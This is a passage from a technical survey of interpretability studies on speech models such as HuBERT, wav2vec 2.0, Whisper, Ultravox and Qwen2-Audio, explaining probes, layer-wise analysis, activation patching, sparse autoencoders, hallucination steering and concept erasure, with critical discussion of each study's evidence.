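To get better labels, the researchers clustered the hidden representations from layer 6 of the trained network into 500 groups, then trained a new network to predict those groups. In the same comparison, the error rate fell to 11.9%, and labels from a further round lowered it to 10.8%. A larger HuBERT, trained on 60,000 hours of speech and combined with a separate language model, reached 4.7% on a clean test set with only ten minutes of transcribed recordings.

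An older model, wav2vec 2.0, also learns by filling gaps, but it needs no separate clustering step. For each gap, it has to distinguish the true content from a set of distractors. The targets come from the network's own lowest layers, so they stay close to the sound.

### What a speech unit stands for

HuBERT's speech units are cluster numbers, and the clustering makes no reference to phonemes, so researchers have to measure how well the two match. Hsu and colleagues used a recogniser to align each recording with its phonemes and counted how often each unit occurred with each phoneme. Their main score is

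PNMI = 1 − H(y|z) / H(y),

where H(y) is the uncertainty about the phoneme y and H(y|z) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the unit z. Suppose a language has four equally common phonemes, p, b, t and d, so that H(y) is 2 bits. If one unit covers p and b and another covers t and d, knowing the unit leaves 1 bit of uncertainty and the score is 0.5. If each phoneme has its own unit, the score is 1.

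Clusters of MFCCs scored about 0.25 with 100 units and 0.29 with 500, while clusters of HuBERT's layer 6 scored about 0.57 and 0.68. Knowing which of the 500 HuBERT units a frame belongs to therefore removes roughly two thirds of the uncertainty about its phoneme, so the units are a useful guide to the sounds but don't identify phonemes reliably. Part of the improvement from 100 to 500 units comes from having more of them. If every frame had its own unit, the score would be perfect but the units would be useless.

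Even a perfect score would not show that the units carry no information about the speaker. If every phoneme had one unit for high voices and another for low voices, each unit would identify its phoneme exactly and also reveal something about the voice. Identifying one of 39 phonemes takes at most 5.3 bits, whereas one of 500 units can carry up to 9.0 bits. The remaining capacity could encode neighbouring sounds, the position within a phoneme or the voice.

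The hidden representations behind the units can contain such information. *Self-Supervised Speech Representation Learning* (2022), a review of the field, lists the speaker, recording channel, language and sentiment among the properties they may encode. Clustering discards much of the detail because all frames in a cluster get the same number, but how much of the voice survives depends on the layer and the number of clusters. The sequence of units also preserves timing. A vowel that lasts 200 ms can produce ten identical units in a row, so the sequence reflects how fast someone speaks. Lee and colleagues removed this information from the translation model's targets by merging runs of the same unit.

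### Where sounds and words appear in the layers

By 2021, researchers had done extensive work on recognisers trained with transcripts but little on models that learn from audio alone. Pasad, Chou and Livescu (2021), in *Layer-wise Analysis of a Self-supervised Speech Representation Model*, examined every layer of wav2vec 2.0. To avoid the design choices that come with training classifiers, they relied mainly on canonical correlation analysis. Let x be the hidden representation of a stretch of speech and y a known description of the same stretch, such as its spectrogram or a vector for the meaning of the word. The method finds the weights v and w for which the two weighted sums correlate most strongly:

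(v₁, w₁) = argmax corr(v·x, w·y).

It then finds further pairs of weights that capture something the earlier pairs missed. The layer's score is a weighted average of all the correlations, with a maximum of 1. Like a linear probe, the method detects only linear relationships and cannot show whether the network uses them.

In the 12-layer version of wav2vec 2.0, the representations in the lowest layers closely resembled a spectrogram. Information about phonemes peaked around layers 6 and 7, and about word meaning around layers 7 and 8. In higher layers, the representations became more like the input again. A 24-layer version trained on 60,000 hours of audio had two peaks for phonemes, one at layer 11 and one at layers 18 and 19. The layers between these peaks were best at identifying words, and information about word meaning peaked at layers 14 to 16.

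The return towards the input probably reflects the training task, since the network has to pick out the hidden piece of sound at the end. After wav2vec 2.0 was trained further on transcripts, the return disappeared from the last few layers, which also encoded word identity better. Pasad and colleagues used these findings to change how they trained the model for recognition, which lowered word error rates when transcripts were scarce.

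A score can fall even if the network still has the information, because transformer layers can move information between time steps and these scores cover only the frames of the phoneme or word in question. For example, the network might store information about "tickets" a few frames after the word ends, outside the frames being scored.

In *Comparative layer-wise analysis of self-supervised speech models*, Pasad, Shi and Livescu (2022) extended the comparison to 11 models. HuBERT and its relatives kept phoneme and word information in higher layers than wav2vec 2.0 did. In a network with random weights, the representations hardly changed from layer to layer, so the patterns came from training, not the architecture. The choice of training target seems to matter most. Phoneme information peaks in a lower layer in the first-round HuBERT, which predicts clusters of MFCCs, than in the version that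 predicts clusters of features from a middle layer.

The researchers then trained speech recognisers and spoken-request classifiers on single layers. A layer's score for word information predicted its usefulness well, with an average rank correlation of 0.90. Layers 22 and 24 of the large wav2vec 2.0 were exceptions. They had a reasonable phoneme score of 0.6, yet recognisers trained on them failed to learn at all. Information that one method can extract may still be in a form that another system cannot easily use.

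### What Whisper encodes beyond the words

OpenAI trained Whisper on 680,000 hours of internet audio paired with text. Its encoder turns a spectrogram into a sequence of vectors. A decoder writes the transcript one token at a time, using cross-attention to draw on the encoder's output, much as Translatotron's decoder does. Training maximises the probability of each correct token given the audio and the tokens before it, so the decoder learns which words tend to follow one another as well as how they sound.

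In *Beyond Transcription*, Glazer, Segal-Feldman and colleagues (2025) studied Whisper large-v3, which has 32 encoder and 32 decoder layers. Linear probes on the encoder identified the speaker's gender with 94.6% accuracy at layer 25, distinguished four English accents with 97.0% accuracy at layer 22, and separated clean recordings from noisy or otherwise difficult ones with 90.0% accuracy at layer 27. The clean and difficult labels follow an existing division of the LibriSpeech audiobook dataset, so the last probe may partly detect difficulties other than noise, such as an unusual way of speaking.

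A transcript requires none of this information, so its presence does not show that Whisper uses it. Results from Qwen2-Audio support this caution. When asked to state the speaker's gender, the model was right 87.8% of the time, less often than the probe on its audio encoder.

The logit lens works on Whisper's decoder, which produces text tokens. Averaged over six languages, the probability of Whisper's final output token stayed low until about layer 20 and then rose sharply. The encoder has no vocabulary, so Glazer and colleagues devised an "encoder lens", which takes the representations from an earlier encoder layer, applies the encoder's final rescaling step and passes the result straight to the decoder.

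Up to about layer 22, this mostly produced empty text or punctuation. Between layers 20 and 27, the decoder sometimes wrote a sentence that began correctly but then stopped matching the recording. For a passage beginning "Yes, I need repose", layer 26 gave "Yes, I need to go to the bathroom". From layer 27, the output was often repetitive, and only the last two layers gave fluent, correct transcripts.

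Whisper's decoder never received representations from these earlier layers in training, so the text it produces from them partly reflects how it reacts to unfamiliar input and doesn't show that words appear in the encoder only at the very end. Qwen2-Audio provides a check because, according to Glazer and colleagues, it uses a frozen copy of the same encoder. Its language model produced accurate transcripts from each of the last five layers, including layers that sent Whisper's decoder into loops, so the words must already have been available there. When Qwen2-Audio received earlier layers, it often wrote "Kids are talking by the door", a sentence probably memorised from an emotion dataset. The sentence appeared at least once for 390 of the 400 recordings.

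### When context overrides sound

Speech recognisers sometimes replace an unusual word with a more likely one. Glazer and colleagues tested this with 700 synthetic recordings in which a speaker says, for example, "white lice" where a listener would expect "white rice". Whisper wrote the expected word in 153 cases, and Qwen2-Audio in 251.

A natural suspect is the decoder, which has learned the patterns of written language. To find out, the researchers used activation patching with white noise as the second recording. They replaced or blended the output of one component at a time with its output for the noise:

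ã = (1 − α) · a + α · a(noise).

In 136 of Whisper's 153 errors, at least one such change restored the word the speaker had said. Encoder changes worked in 130 cases and decoder changes in 126. Glazer and colleagues conclude that the encoder already contains expectations about meaning, which can override the sound.

The result makes it unlikely that the encoder and decoder have strictly separate roles, but it does not show where the errors originate. The counts imply that at least 120 of the errors could be corrected by changing either the encoder or the decoder. Noise in one component may simply weaken the model's bias toward "rice" enough for it to output "lice", wherever that bias arose. The experiment also covers only the sentences that Whisper got wrong, so it does not measure how many correct words the same changes would damage.

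Probes offer separate evidence that the encoder represents meaning. The researchers generated synthetic speech for words from groups such as fruits, clothing and countries, and trained probes to tell pairs of groups apart. Accuracy rose through the encoder to an average of 85.6% at the last layer. Sound could explain part of this accuracy. For example, many country names end in "-ia". But the lower layers encode sound too, so sound alone does not easily explain why accuracy keeps rising in the upper layers.

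### Repetition loops

Whisper sometimes repeats itself endlessly. If someone says "hey" ten times, it may write the word hundreds of times. Glazer and colleagues collected 102 English and Japanese recordings that tend to cause such loops. In each decoder layer, they either set one component's output to zero or replaced it with that component's output for a clean recording without repetition.

Only the cross-attention components made a difference. Patching cross-attention in layer 23 stopped 76% of the loops, and patching it in layer 18 stopped another 13%. Each layer's cross-attention has 20 heads, units that gather information in parallel. Changing a single head in layer 18 suppressed 78.1% of the repetition.

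These figures show that engineers can stop most loops with a very small change, but they are weaker evidence about why the loops start. Changing only layer 23 stops about three quarters of the loops, and so does changing only one head in layer 18, so many loops must depend on both. All 102 recordings were prone to loops, so engineers would still have to test the change on ordinary speech, including speech in which the speaker repeats a word, before using it.

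### Sparse autoencoders

Probes can find only the properties that researchers think to label. Sparse autoencoders instead learn recurring patterns directly from the hidden representations. They are based on the idea that a network encodes more properties than its vectors have numbers, so each number helps encode many properties.

Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues (2026), in *AudioSAE*, trained such autoencoders on all 12 encoder layers of the base version of HuBERT and the small version of Whisper. The training data came to about 2,800 hours of speech, music and other sounds. For a hidden representation x, the autoencoder computes a list of features f and then rebuilds x from them:

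f = σ(W₁x + b₁)
x̂ = W₂f + b₂.

Each column of W₂ is a direction in the hidden representation, so x̂ is a sum of directions, weighted by the features. Here x has 768 numbers and f has 6,144. The function σ keeps f sparse, meaning that most features are zero at any moment. A common training loss is

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · Ω(f),

where Ω penalises active features, for example by adding up their absolute values. Aparin and colleagues use only the first term, because their σ enforces sparsity directly. In a batch of n frames, it keeps the 50n largest feature values and sets the rest to zero, which leaves an average of 50 active features per frame.

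Some of the resulting features are easy to interpret, such as those that respond to laughter, whispering, or the beginning or end of speech. For others, the description depends heavily on the method. The researchers had one model caption the sounds that activate a feature and another summarise the captions. For a feature that responds to the syllable "ba", this produced "a man is speaking". The captioning model was trained mainly on music and environmental sounds, so it missed the phonetic detail.

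If features reflect the structure of the speech model, a second autoencoder with a different random start should find many of the same ones. Aparin and colleagues count two features as a match if

(frames where both are active) / (frames where at least one is active) > 0.5.

If two features are each active on 100 frames and share 70 of them, the ratio is 70/130, or 0.54, and they match. According to the paper's summary, over 50% of the features recur. The detailed counts are for HuBERT, and the results are more mixed when those counts are taken as shares of all 6,144 features.

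| HuBERT layer | Speech | Environmental sounds | Music |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 7% | 6% |
| 4 | 29% | 23% | 25% |
| 7 | 48% | 37% | 41% |
| 10 | 70% | 44% | 55% |
| 12 | 51% | 30% | 37% |

The claim holds for speech at layers 10 and 12, and for music at layer 10. In the lowest layers, the great majority of features do not recur. Some of these may never activate on the test recordings and so cannot match anything. Still, an engineer should check whether a low-layer feature appears in a second training run before relying on it.

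### How separate are the concepts?

Aparin and colleagues also tested whether they could erase one concept and leave others intact. They used recordings of five people pronouncing letters of the alphabet and ranked HuBERT's features by how well they distinguish the letter "A" from the other vowels. They then removed the features in that order and trained a new classifier after each step. Once they had removed 1,152 features, or 19% of the total, the classifier could hardly recognise "A". Classifiers still recognised the other vowels well until more than 27% of the features were gone.

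Erasing a concept takes 19 to 27% of the features, which the summary presents as effective separation. There is a range in which "A" is gone and the other vowels survive. But more than a thousand features is a lot for one spoken letter, and the researchers note that autoencoders for text models can need only tens of features to remove a concept such as gender.

In the opposite test, one or two of the best features were enough to recognise a vowel with high accuracy. The autoencoder therefore isolates a clear signal for "A", but weaker traces of it remain in many other features. Tests on gender, accent, emotion and noise gave similar results. For tasks with two categories, about 10 to 150 features carried most of the relevant information, but erasing it completely required removing around 2,000 features.

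The share of features needed to erase a vowel also depends on the classifier. With regularisation, which discourages large weights, 3 to 6% was enough. Aparin and colleagues prefer the classifier without regularisation, because a regularised one may miss information that is still there. But the unregularised classifier had more features than training examples and was numerically unstable, so neither percentage is a firm measurement.

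The few strongest features may be enough to show what a speech model has encoded. Guaranteeing that a system cannot use a speaker's accent is much harder, because switching off those features leaves many other traces of the accent.

### Text that nobody spoke

Whisper can write fluent sentences, called hallucinations, for recordings that contain only noise or silence. One likely cause is that some training clips without speech come with unrelated text.

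Glazer and colleagues collected noises that Whisper had transcribed as coherent words and compared them with real speech. A linear probe on the decoder's state at the last token separated the two perfectly at layers 10 to 28, so the decoder holds information that could help to detect these errors. Whisper may encode this information without using it, since it wrote the words anyway. However, the probe reads the state after the text is complete, so it may respond to the odd text instead of the sound.

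Another of their probes separated perfect transcripts from very poor ones, with 93.4% accuracy on LibriSpeech and 88.1% on a more varied dataset. The researchers describe this as predicting hallucinations, but they selected the examples by word error rate. Whisper makes few errors on clean LibriSpeech recordings, so many of the 200 worst transcripts probably contain ordinary mistakes rather than hallucinations. The researchers also left out transcripts of middling quality, which makes the task easier than monitoring a recogniser in use.

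Aparin and colleagues used steering to try to prevent the false text. Whisper computes a probability that a clip contains no speech, and they counted a false detection whenever this probability fell below 0.5 for a clip of noise. They identified the 100 autoencoder features that best predict false detections and shifted them in the opposite direction while Whisper ran. The average false detection rate fell from 37% to 11%, while the word error rate on speech rose from 5.1% to 5.5%. Tripling the strength of the shift almost eliminated false detections but raised the word error rate to 98.4%.

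The 70% therefore refers to Whisper's own estimate, not a count of invented sentences. On one of the three noise datasets, inserting the autoencoder without steering lowered the rate from 51% to 36%. The researchers could not explain this.

In June, several members of the team examined the problem more closely in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026). They count every noise clip that passes Whisper's built-in filter as a hallucination. The filter discards a segment if the no-speech probability is above 0.6 and the average log-probability of the text is below −1. A linear classifier on the encoder can predict which clips will pass moderately well. Given a random clip that passes the filter and one that does not, it ranks them correctly about 74 to 80% of the time, averaged over the layers,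 and does better on later layers.

For steering, they add

f′ = f + α · s · f̄,

where f̄ is each feature's average value. The sign s is −1 for features that predict hallucinations, +1 for features that predict their absence and 0 for all features outside a small selected set. The alternative is ordinary activation steering with a single direction. The table gives results on the full noise test set, on clean English speech and on Chinese speech from the AISHELL-1 dataset, where the measure is the character error rate.

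| Model and intervention | Hallucination rate | English word errors | Chinese character errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, none | 72.6% | 3.5% | 27.0% |
| Small, one direction at the last layer | 65.6% | 3.5% | 33.0% |
| Small, 25 features at the last layer | 14.1% | 4.5% | 93.0% |
| Large-v3, none | 86.9% | 2.1% | 10.5% |
| Large-v3, one direction at the last layer | 82.4% | 4.1% | 14.2% |
| Large-v3, 10 features at the last layer | 29.0% | 2.4% | 39.3% |
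| Large-v3, 10 features at layers 26 and 32 | 27.3% | 3.7% | 66.2% |

On English speech, steering a few features works much better than adding a single direction, but on Chinese it makes the recogniser nearly useless. Aparin and colleagues suggest that the autoencoder, which was not trained on Chinese speech, distorts the representations the decoder needs. Inserting the autoencoder, even without steering, raised the small model's average error rate on AISHELL-1 from 27% to 36%.

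A low hallucination rate alone also doesn't show that steering worked. When the researchers steered the first layer of the small model, the hallucination rate fell to 0.9%, but the word error rate on clean English rose to 124%, which is possible because extra words count as errors. Whisper produced almost no false detections because steering had badly damaged its representation of sound in general.

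The labels limit the study too, because the filter never checks the content of the text. A clip with a no-speech probability of 0.95 still counts as a hallucination if Whisper assigns a high probability to the text it wrote. About 4% of the test clips also carry tags for speech, music or other human sounds, so a few of the supposed hallucinations may be correct transcripts. Counting the sentences that Whisper writes for verified noise would be more reliable.

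### Attributing an output to parts of the sound

The methods so far examine hidden representations. Feature attribution scores each part of the input by how much it contributed to a particular output. For text, the parts are usually words, and for images they are pixels. Fucci, Savoldi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Explainability for Speech Models* that speech has no single obvious choice. A recording can be represented as a waveform (often with 16,000 values per second), a spectrogram or a set of MFCCs.

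Whether scores are assigned to the waveform or the spectrogram determines what an explanation can show. Suppose an engineer wants to know whether the "r" in Whisper's "white rice" came from the recording or only from the context. The sounds l and r differ mainly in how their energy is spread over frequencies. Scores for a waveform can show that the start of the word mattered, but not which frequencies did. A spectrogram might give one frequency band a score of +0.6 in favour of "rice" and another a score of −0.6. Adding these into a single score for that moment gives zero, which makes the moment look irrelevant even though it contains strong evidence both for and against "rice".

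Fucci and colleagues recommend explaining a model in terms of the input it actually receives, with all its dimensions. They criticise an earlier study for using waveforms to explain two speech recognisers, one of which took spectrograms as input and the other MFCCs. By this standard, an explanation of Whisper should use spectrograms and an explanation of wav2vec 2.0 should use waveforms, which makes the explanations hard to compare. Scores for MFCCs may reflect a model's input faithfully, but even specialists struggle to connect a coefficient with a particular sound. Spectrograms have given clearer results. One study used them to find that classifiers of speaker gender rely on low frequencies, where the pitch of the voice lies.

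Researchers must also decide how finely to divide time. Some group the frames into words or phonemes before they compute the scores, which makes the result easier to read but assumes that the model works with the same units. Fucci and colleagues advise scoring the smallest units and grouping them afterwards. In "white lice", part of the evidence for the "l" may lie in the last few milliseconds of "white", because speakers start to form one sound while finishing another. Scoring each word as a block would attribute that evidence to "white".

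## Ultravox and Qwen2-Audio: comparing speech models with matched pipelines

Ultravox and Qwen2-Audio both process speech with an encoder derived from Whisper, and both answer in text without producing a transcript of the question. Billa compared them with pipelines that combine Whisper and an ordinary LLM to see how differently the two designs behave. Billa also searched the two speech LLMs for something like an internal transcript.

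### Holding the language model constant

A speech LLM and a pipeline may answer differently because they contain different language models. If only one LLM can identify a mountie as a Canadian police officer, their answers to a question about mounties will differ even if both systems recognise the word. Billa therefore paired Whisper with the LLM inside each open speech model, so that only the path from sound to language model differs. For Ultravox, that LLM is Llama 3.1 8B.

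Three of the tasks are classifying the topic of a news story, classifying the sentiment of a sentence and answering a commonsense question. These depend almost entirely on the words, so their acoustic surplus (what the audio adds to the transcript) is close to zero. Billa used synthetic voices for all three. The other two tasks are recognizing emotion and detecting sarcasm in clips from television shows, where the tone of voice should matter.

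Billa hypothesizes that when the surplus is zero, a speech LLM and its matched pipeline will give the same answers, including the same wrong ones. Two systems with the same information can still make different mistakes, so this doesn't follow from the definition of the surplus. If they make the same mistakes, that is evidence that they process the information similarly.

### Measuring agreement

Billa measures agreement with Cohen's kappa:

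κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ).

Here pₒ is the share of examples on which two systems give the same answer, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance if each gave its usual mix of answers at random. If two systems each label half of all sentences "positive", pₑ is 0.5. If they agree on 88 of 100 sentences, κ is 0.38/0.5, or 0.76.

| Task | Options | Ultravox and its pipeline (κ) | Same wrong answer when both err | Qwen2-Audio and its pipeline (κ) |
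|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topic | 4 | 0.93 | 96% | 0.85 |
| Commonsense question | 5 | 0.78 | 85% | 0.54 to 0.85 |
| Sentiment | 2 | 0.75 | not informative | 0.54 |
| Emotion | 7 | 0.52 | 68% | 0.30 |
| Sarcasm | 2 | 0.55 | not informative | 0.05 |

For comparison, agreement between two pipelines with the same LLM but different sizes of Whisper was 0.93 to 0.98 on the three word-based tasks. On news topics, Ultravox is about as close to its pipeline as these two pipelines are to each other. On commonsense questions, agreement was 0.96 between the two pipelines but only 0.78 between Ultravox and its pipeline. If Ultravox and its pipeline each choose the five options about equally often, 0.78 means they disagree on roughly 18% of the questions. Neither was significantly more accurate than the other, so the disagreements mostly cancel out in the overall score.

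The choice of LLM clearly affected the results. When Billa compared Ultravox with a pipeline built on Qwen2.5 7B instead of Llama, κ on the commonsense questions was 0.65. A researcher who used only that pipeline would have attributed too much of the difference to the audio.

Kappa corrects for how often the systems give each answer, but not for how often they are right. Two systems that are each 83% accurate on four news topics will agree on many stories because both are correct. Even if their mistakes are unrelated, κ comes to about 0.60. The overlap of errors is more revealing:

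overlap = P(same wrong answer | both wrong).

When Ultravox and its matched pipeline both misclassified a news story, they chose the same wrong topic 96% of the time, compared with the one third expected if both chose at random among the wrong topics. Random choice is a weak baseline, though, because some stories are easy for any system to misclassify in the same way. For example, both classified a story about a partnership between Cisco and Microsoft as business, while the dataset labels it science and technology. In Billa's comparison with mismatched pipelines, the overlap was consistently lower when the LLMs differed, so the shared LLM probably causes many of the shared mistakes. The transcript was correct for 81% of the news stories that both systems got wrong.

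### Why Ultravox agrees with its pipeline

Ultravox's training makes this agreement much less surprising. According to the *Model Card for Ultravox* for version 0.6, which Billa tested, the developers kept the LLM's weights frozen and trained only the Whisper encoder and the adapter that connects it to the LLM. Training pushes the speech model to match the scores that the text LLM gives to each possible next token. A typical loss of this kind is

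L = Σₜ KL( p(yₜ | transcript, earlier tokens) ‖ p(yₜ | audio, earlier tokens) ),

where KL measures how far the second probability distribution is from the first and is zero when they are identical. The *Model Card for Ultravox* for the older version 0.3 adds that Llama itself wrote continuations of the transcripts for the training data.

A speaker can say "great, another meeting" sincerely or sarcastically. The transcript is the same, so the text LLM provides the same target for both recordings. If the speech model responds differently to the two tones, at least one response will miss the target and the loss will rise. Ultravox learned to behave like Llama reading a transcript, and the high agreement shows that this training worked. That agreement is weaker evidence about speech models that learn in other ways, especially those that must also produce a suitable tone of voice.

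### "Mountie" and "Amante"

One of the commonsense questions involves a mountie at a subway station, and the correct answer is Toronto. Whisper transcribed "mountie" as "Amante", which removed the only clue to Canada, and the pipeline answered New York City. Ultravox gave the same wrong answer.

The pipeline's operator can see from the transcript that the LLM never received the word "mountie", so the recogniser needs improving. Ultravox's operator has only the recording and the answer "New York City". Billa counts this as the same recognition error in both systems, which is plausible because their encoders are closely related. But Ultravox may instead have recognised "mountie" and chosen New York because of the subway.

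Because Llama is frozen and publicly available, the operator can test this by typing the question with the correct word. If Llama answers Toronto, the error probably came from Ultravox's speech recognition. If it answers New York City, Llama would have failed even with a perfect transcript. In the sentiment test, 66% of the errors that Ultravox shared with its pipeline involved a faulty transcript, since losing a single "not" can reverse the meaning.

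### Is Qwen2-Audio's pipeline really a match?

Qwen2-Audio agrees much less with its pipeline, and Billa concludes that it processes speech differently. However, the pipeline probably contains the wrong LLM. Billa used Qwen2-7B, but the *Qwen2-Audio Technical Report* (Chu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) names the older Qwen-7B as the model's foundation, as does *MISHAP-Bench* (2026), a test of audio models.

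The layer count and vector size also suggest that Qwen2-Audio uses the older LLM, Qwen-7B. Billa reports results from layer 31 of Qwen2-Audio and hidden vectors of roughly 4,096 numbers. This fits Qwen-7B, which has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers according to *Qwen-Audio* (2023), the paper on Qwen2-Audio's predecessor. *Qwen2 Technical Report* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) lists only 28 layers and vectors of 3,584 numbers for Qwen2-7B.

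The mismatch could explain why κ on the sentiment task fell from 0.62 to 0.54 when Billa replaced Qwen2.5 with the supposedly matching LLM. Even Qwen-7B would not be an exact match, because Chu and colleagues trained the LLM further on audio and then tuned it to human preferences. The lower agreement may therefore come from the language model, the audio processing or both. On sarcasm, agreement was close to zero, but this does not show that Qwen2-Audio makes good use of the tone of voice, because its accuracy of 52.8% on a two-way task was barely better than guessing.

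Billa also attributes some of the model's behaviour to cross-attention between the encoder and the LLM, but Chu and colleagues describe no such component. In their design, a pooling layer halves the length of the encoder's output, and the LLM receives one vector for every 40 ms of sound. They also list the encoder's weights among those they trained, although Glazer and colleagues call the encoder a frozen copy of Whisper's.

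### Background noise

For the three word-based tasks, Billa mixed the sound of many people talking into the recordings, at several volumes. Engineers express the volume as a signal-to-noise ratio,

SNR = 10 · log₁₀(power of the speech / power of the noise),

which is 0 dB when the speech and the noise are equally strong. At this level, a pipeline of Whisper and Qwen2.5 lost between 0.5 and 4.2 percentage points of accuracy. On the sentiment and commonsense tasks, the speech LLMs lost between 3.9 and 12.7 points.

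Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose internals Billa could not inspect, was the most sensitive to noise. Its accuracy at recognising sentiment was 2.0 points higher than the pipeline's on clean speech but 5.6 points lower at 0 dB. A developer who compared the two only on clean recordings could therefore choose the wrong one for a noisy train station.

Billa credits Whisper's large and varied training data for the pipeline's robustness. That can't be the whole explanation, because Ultravox and Qwen2-Audio also use encoders derived from Whisper. The pipeline also uses Whisper's decoder, which can supply likely words where noise obscures the sounds. Determining whether this accounts for the difference would require a separate test.

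Papi and colleagues found nearly the opposite for translation, where noise often led the pipelines' recognisers to invent text. The difference in tasks may explain part of the conflict, since a few correct keywords are enough to identify a news story as sport, but every invented phrase makes a translation worse. The two studies also used different models, so neither result shows that one design is generally more robust.

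### Looking for a transcript in the hidden layers

Billa searched for words inside the models by running 1,000 recordings through Ultravox, Qwen2-Audio and Whisper's encoder and examining nine layers of each. One method was a linear probe that predicts a letter or a blank for each time step. Merging repeated letters and then dropping the blanks turns "c, c, blank, a, t, t" into "cat". The score is one minus the character error rate, so a perfect transcript scores 1.

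The other method was the logit lens, which applies the model's output layer to the activations of earlier layers. Its score is precision, the share of decoded tokens that appear anywhere in the correct transcript.

| Layer | Ultravox, probe | Qwen2-Audio, probe | Whisper, probe | Ultravox, logit lens | Qwen2-Audio, logit lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 8 | 0.00 | 0.49 | 0.19 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
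| 16 | 0.07 | 0.51 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 24 | 0.11 | 0.43 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| 31 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.22 |

Billa interprets the probe scores to mean that Qwen2-Audio's encoder does most of the recognition before its LLM starts, while Ultravox's LLM gradually assembles the words itself.

The scores for Whisper make this reading doubtful. Whisper's decoder writes accurate transcripts from the encoder's last layer, yet the probe scores only 0.26 there. The words must be available in some form, but a linear probe that looks at one time step at a time cannot recover most of them. The same may be true of Ultravox at layer 0, where the probe scores 0.03. The rise to 0.20 shows that letters become easier for the probe to read, but not that the words were absent at layer 0.

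The logit lens gives more direct evidence because it decodes actual words. In Ultravox, precision, the share of decoded tokens that appear in the transcript, rises from almost zero at layer 12 to 0.34 at layer 31, the last layer probed. For a recording that includes the phrase "House of Commons on April 27th 1992", the lens produced "the House of Commons in July". This is a form of implicit transcription, since the model was never asked to transcribe, but about two thirds of the decoded tokens are not in the transcript. Precision also ignores word order and counts common words such as "the" that could match many recordings.

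Part of the mismatch may arise because the output layer predicts the next token, so "in July" may be a guess about how the sentence will continue. The comparison between the two models is also uneven, since Billa applied the lens only to the audio positions in Ultravox but to all positions in Qwen2-Audio.

### Giving the decoded text to a second Llama

Billa then tested whether the words decoded by the lens at layer 31 contain enough information to reproduce Ultravox's answers. Billa gave these words and the original instructions to a separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B and compared its answers with Ultravox's.

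On news topics, the copy agreed with Ultravox at κ = 0.94, slightly more than the Whisper pipeline did, and classified 88.1% of the stories correctly. On sentiment, agreement fell to 0.14, and the copy's accuracy was 51.3%, no better than guessing, while Ultravox reached 84.2% on the same examples. On commonsense questions, agreement was 0.25, and the copy answered 33.1% correctly, compared with Ultravox's 66.9%.

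Ultravox must therefore use information about the words that is missing from the decoded text. An operator who logged this text instead of a transcript would learn what a conversation was about, but often not whether the speaker liked or disliked something.

The success on news topics does not prove that Ultravox relies on these words either. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, so layer 31 is the last one if Billa numbers them from 0. When the model writes its answer, attention in each layer uses the previous layer's output at the audio positions, so the last layer's output at those positions is never used. In that case, the words at layer 31 are a by-product, and any words that influence the answer would have to be present in earlier layers, where the lens finds far fewer of them.

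### Concept erasure

To test whether the models need their internal text, Billa used a method of concept erasure called LEACE. *LEACE* (2023) proves that no linear classifier can do better than a constant guess exactly when all classes have the same average representation. Among the linear edits that achieve this, the method chooses the one that changes the representation x least:

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ).

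Here μ is the average representation, and W rescales the data to have equal variance in all directions. P then selects the directions that vary with the concept, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling.

Suppose the hidden representation is a pair of unrelated numbers, one for pitch and one for the words. Sincere recordings have an average pitch value of 2 and sarcastic ones an average of 4, and both types are equally common. LEACE sets the pitch value to 3 in every recording and leaves the other number alone. If sincere recordings instead always have a pitch value of 3, and sarcastic ones have 1 or 5 equally often, both averages are already 3, so LEACE changes nothing. A rule based on the distance from 3 can still separate the two types perfectly, and a neural network could learn such a rule.

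*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) explains that LEACE removes at most one direction for a concept with two classes. Billa's main text eraser removes 159 directions, selected because they help predict the first word of each recording. Two smaller erasers target letters, one by their position in time and the other by how often they occur. As controls, Billa removed 159 random directions and, separately, the directions for pitch and energy. The table gives Ultravox's accuracy with each eraser and, in the last row, the accuracy of guessing.

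| Erased from Ultravox | News | Sentiment | Commonsense | Emotion | Sarcasm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 82.9% | 86.1% | 70.4% | 40.8% | 57.2% |
| First-word directions | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Letters by position | 9.0% | 63.8% | 44.9% | 3.1% | 32.5% |
| Letter frequencies | 5.9% | 19.4% | 19.6% | 3.1% | 34.5% |
| Pitch and energy | 70.0% | 70.4% | 50.8% | 37.7% | 53.2% |
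| Random directions | 78.9% | 84.6% | 58.6% | 18.9% | 51.2% |
| Accuracy of guessing | 25% | 50% | 20% | 14% | 50% |

Qwen2-Audio's accuracy fell to 0.0% on every task after the first-word erasure. Billa concludes that text representations are causally necessary in both models. But a model that had lost only the words would still answer "positive" or "negative" and be right about half the time. It is much more likely that Qwen2-Audio failed to produce valid answers than that it identified each correct answer and chose the opposite.

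The way Billa applied the erasers could easily have this effect. They operate at nine layers on every step, including while the model writes its reply, and the directions that help predict a spoken word may also be ones the LLM needs to choose its own next word. Billa had already seen something similar with the standard version of LEACE, which made the model collapse because its average μ came from audio and did not suit the text of the reply. The final experiments leave out that term, but the rest of the eraser still comes from audio.

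The random control shows that removing 159 directions doesn't necessarily destroy the model, although the control more than halved accuracy on emotion. But random directions may carry much less information than those an eraser selects. A follow-up study, *Modality Collapse as Mismatched Decoding* (Billa, 2026), suggests how large the difference could be. At the output of Ultravox's adapter, 11 directions chosen from the data accounted for 63.6% of the variance, while 11 random ones accounted for 2.8%.

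A more informative experiment would erase the words only at the audio positions and leave the reply untouched. Researchers could also apply the eraser while typing the questions as text. If accuracy still fell to zero, the eraser would be damaging the model's use of language in general. The current experiment shows that the erased directions matter to how Ultravox works, but not that it uses an internal transcript to answer. Any system needs information about the words to classify a news story, and it is still unclear what form that information takes.

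### Tone of voice that the models barely use

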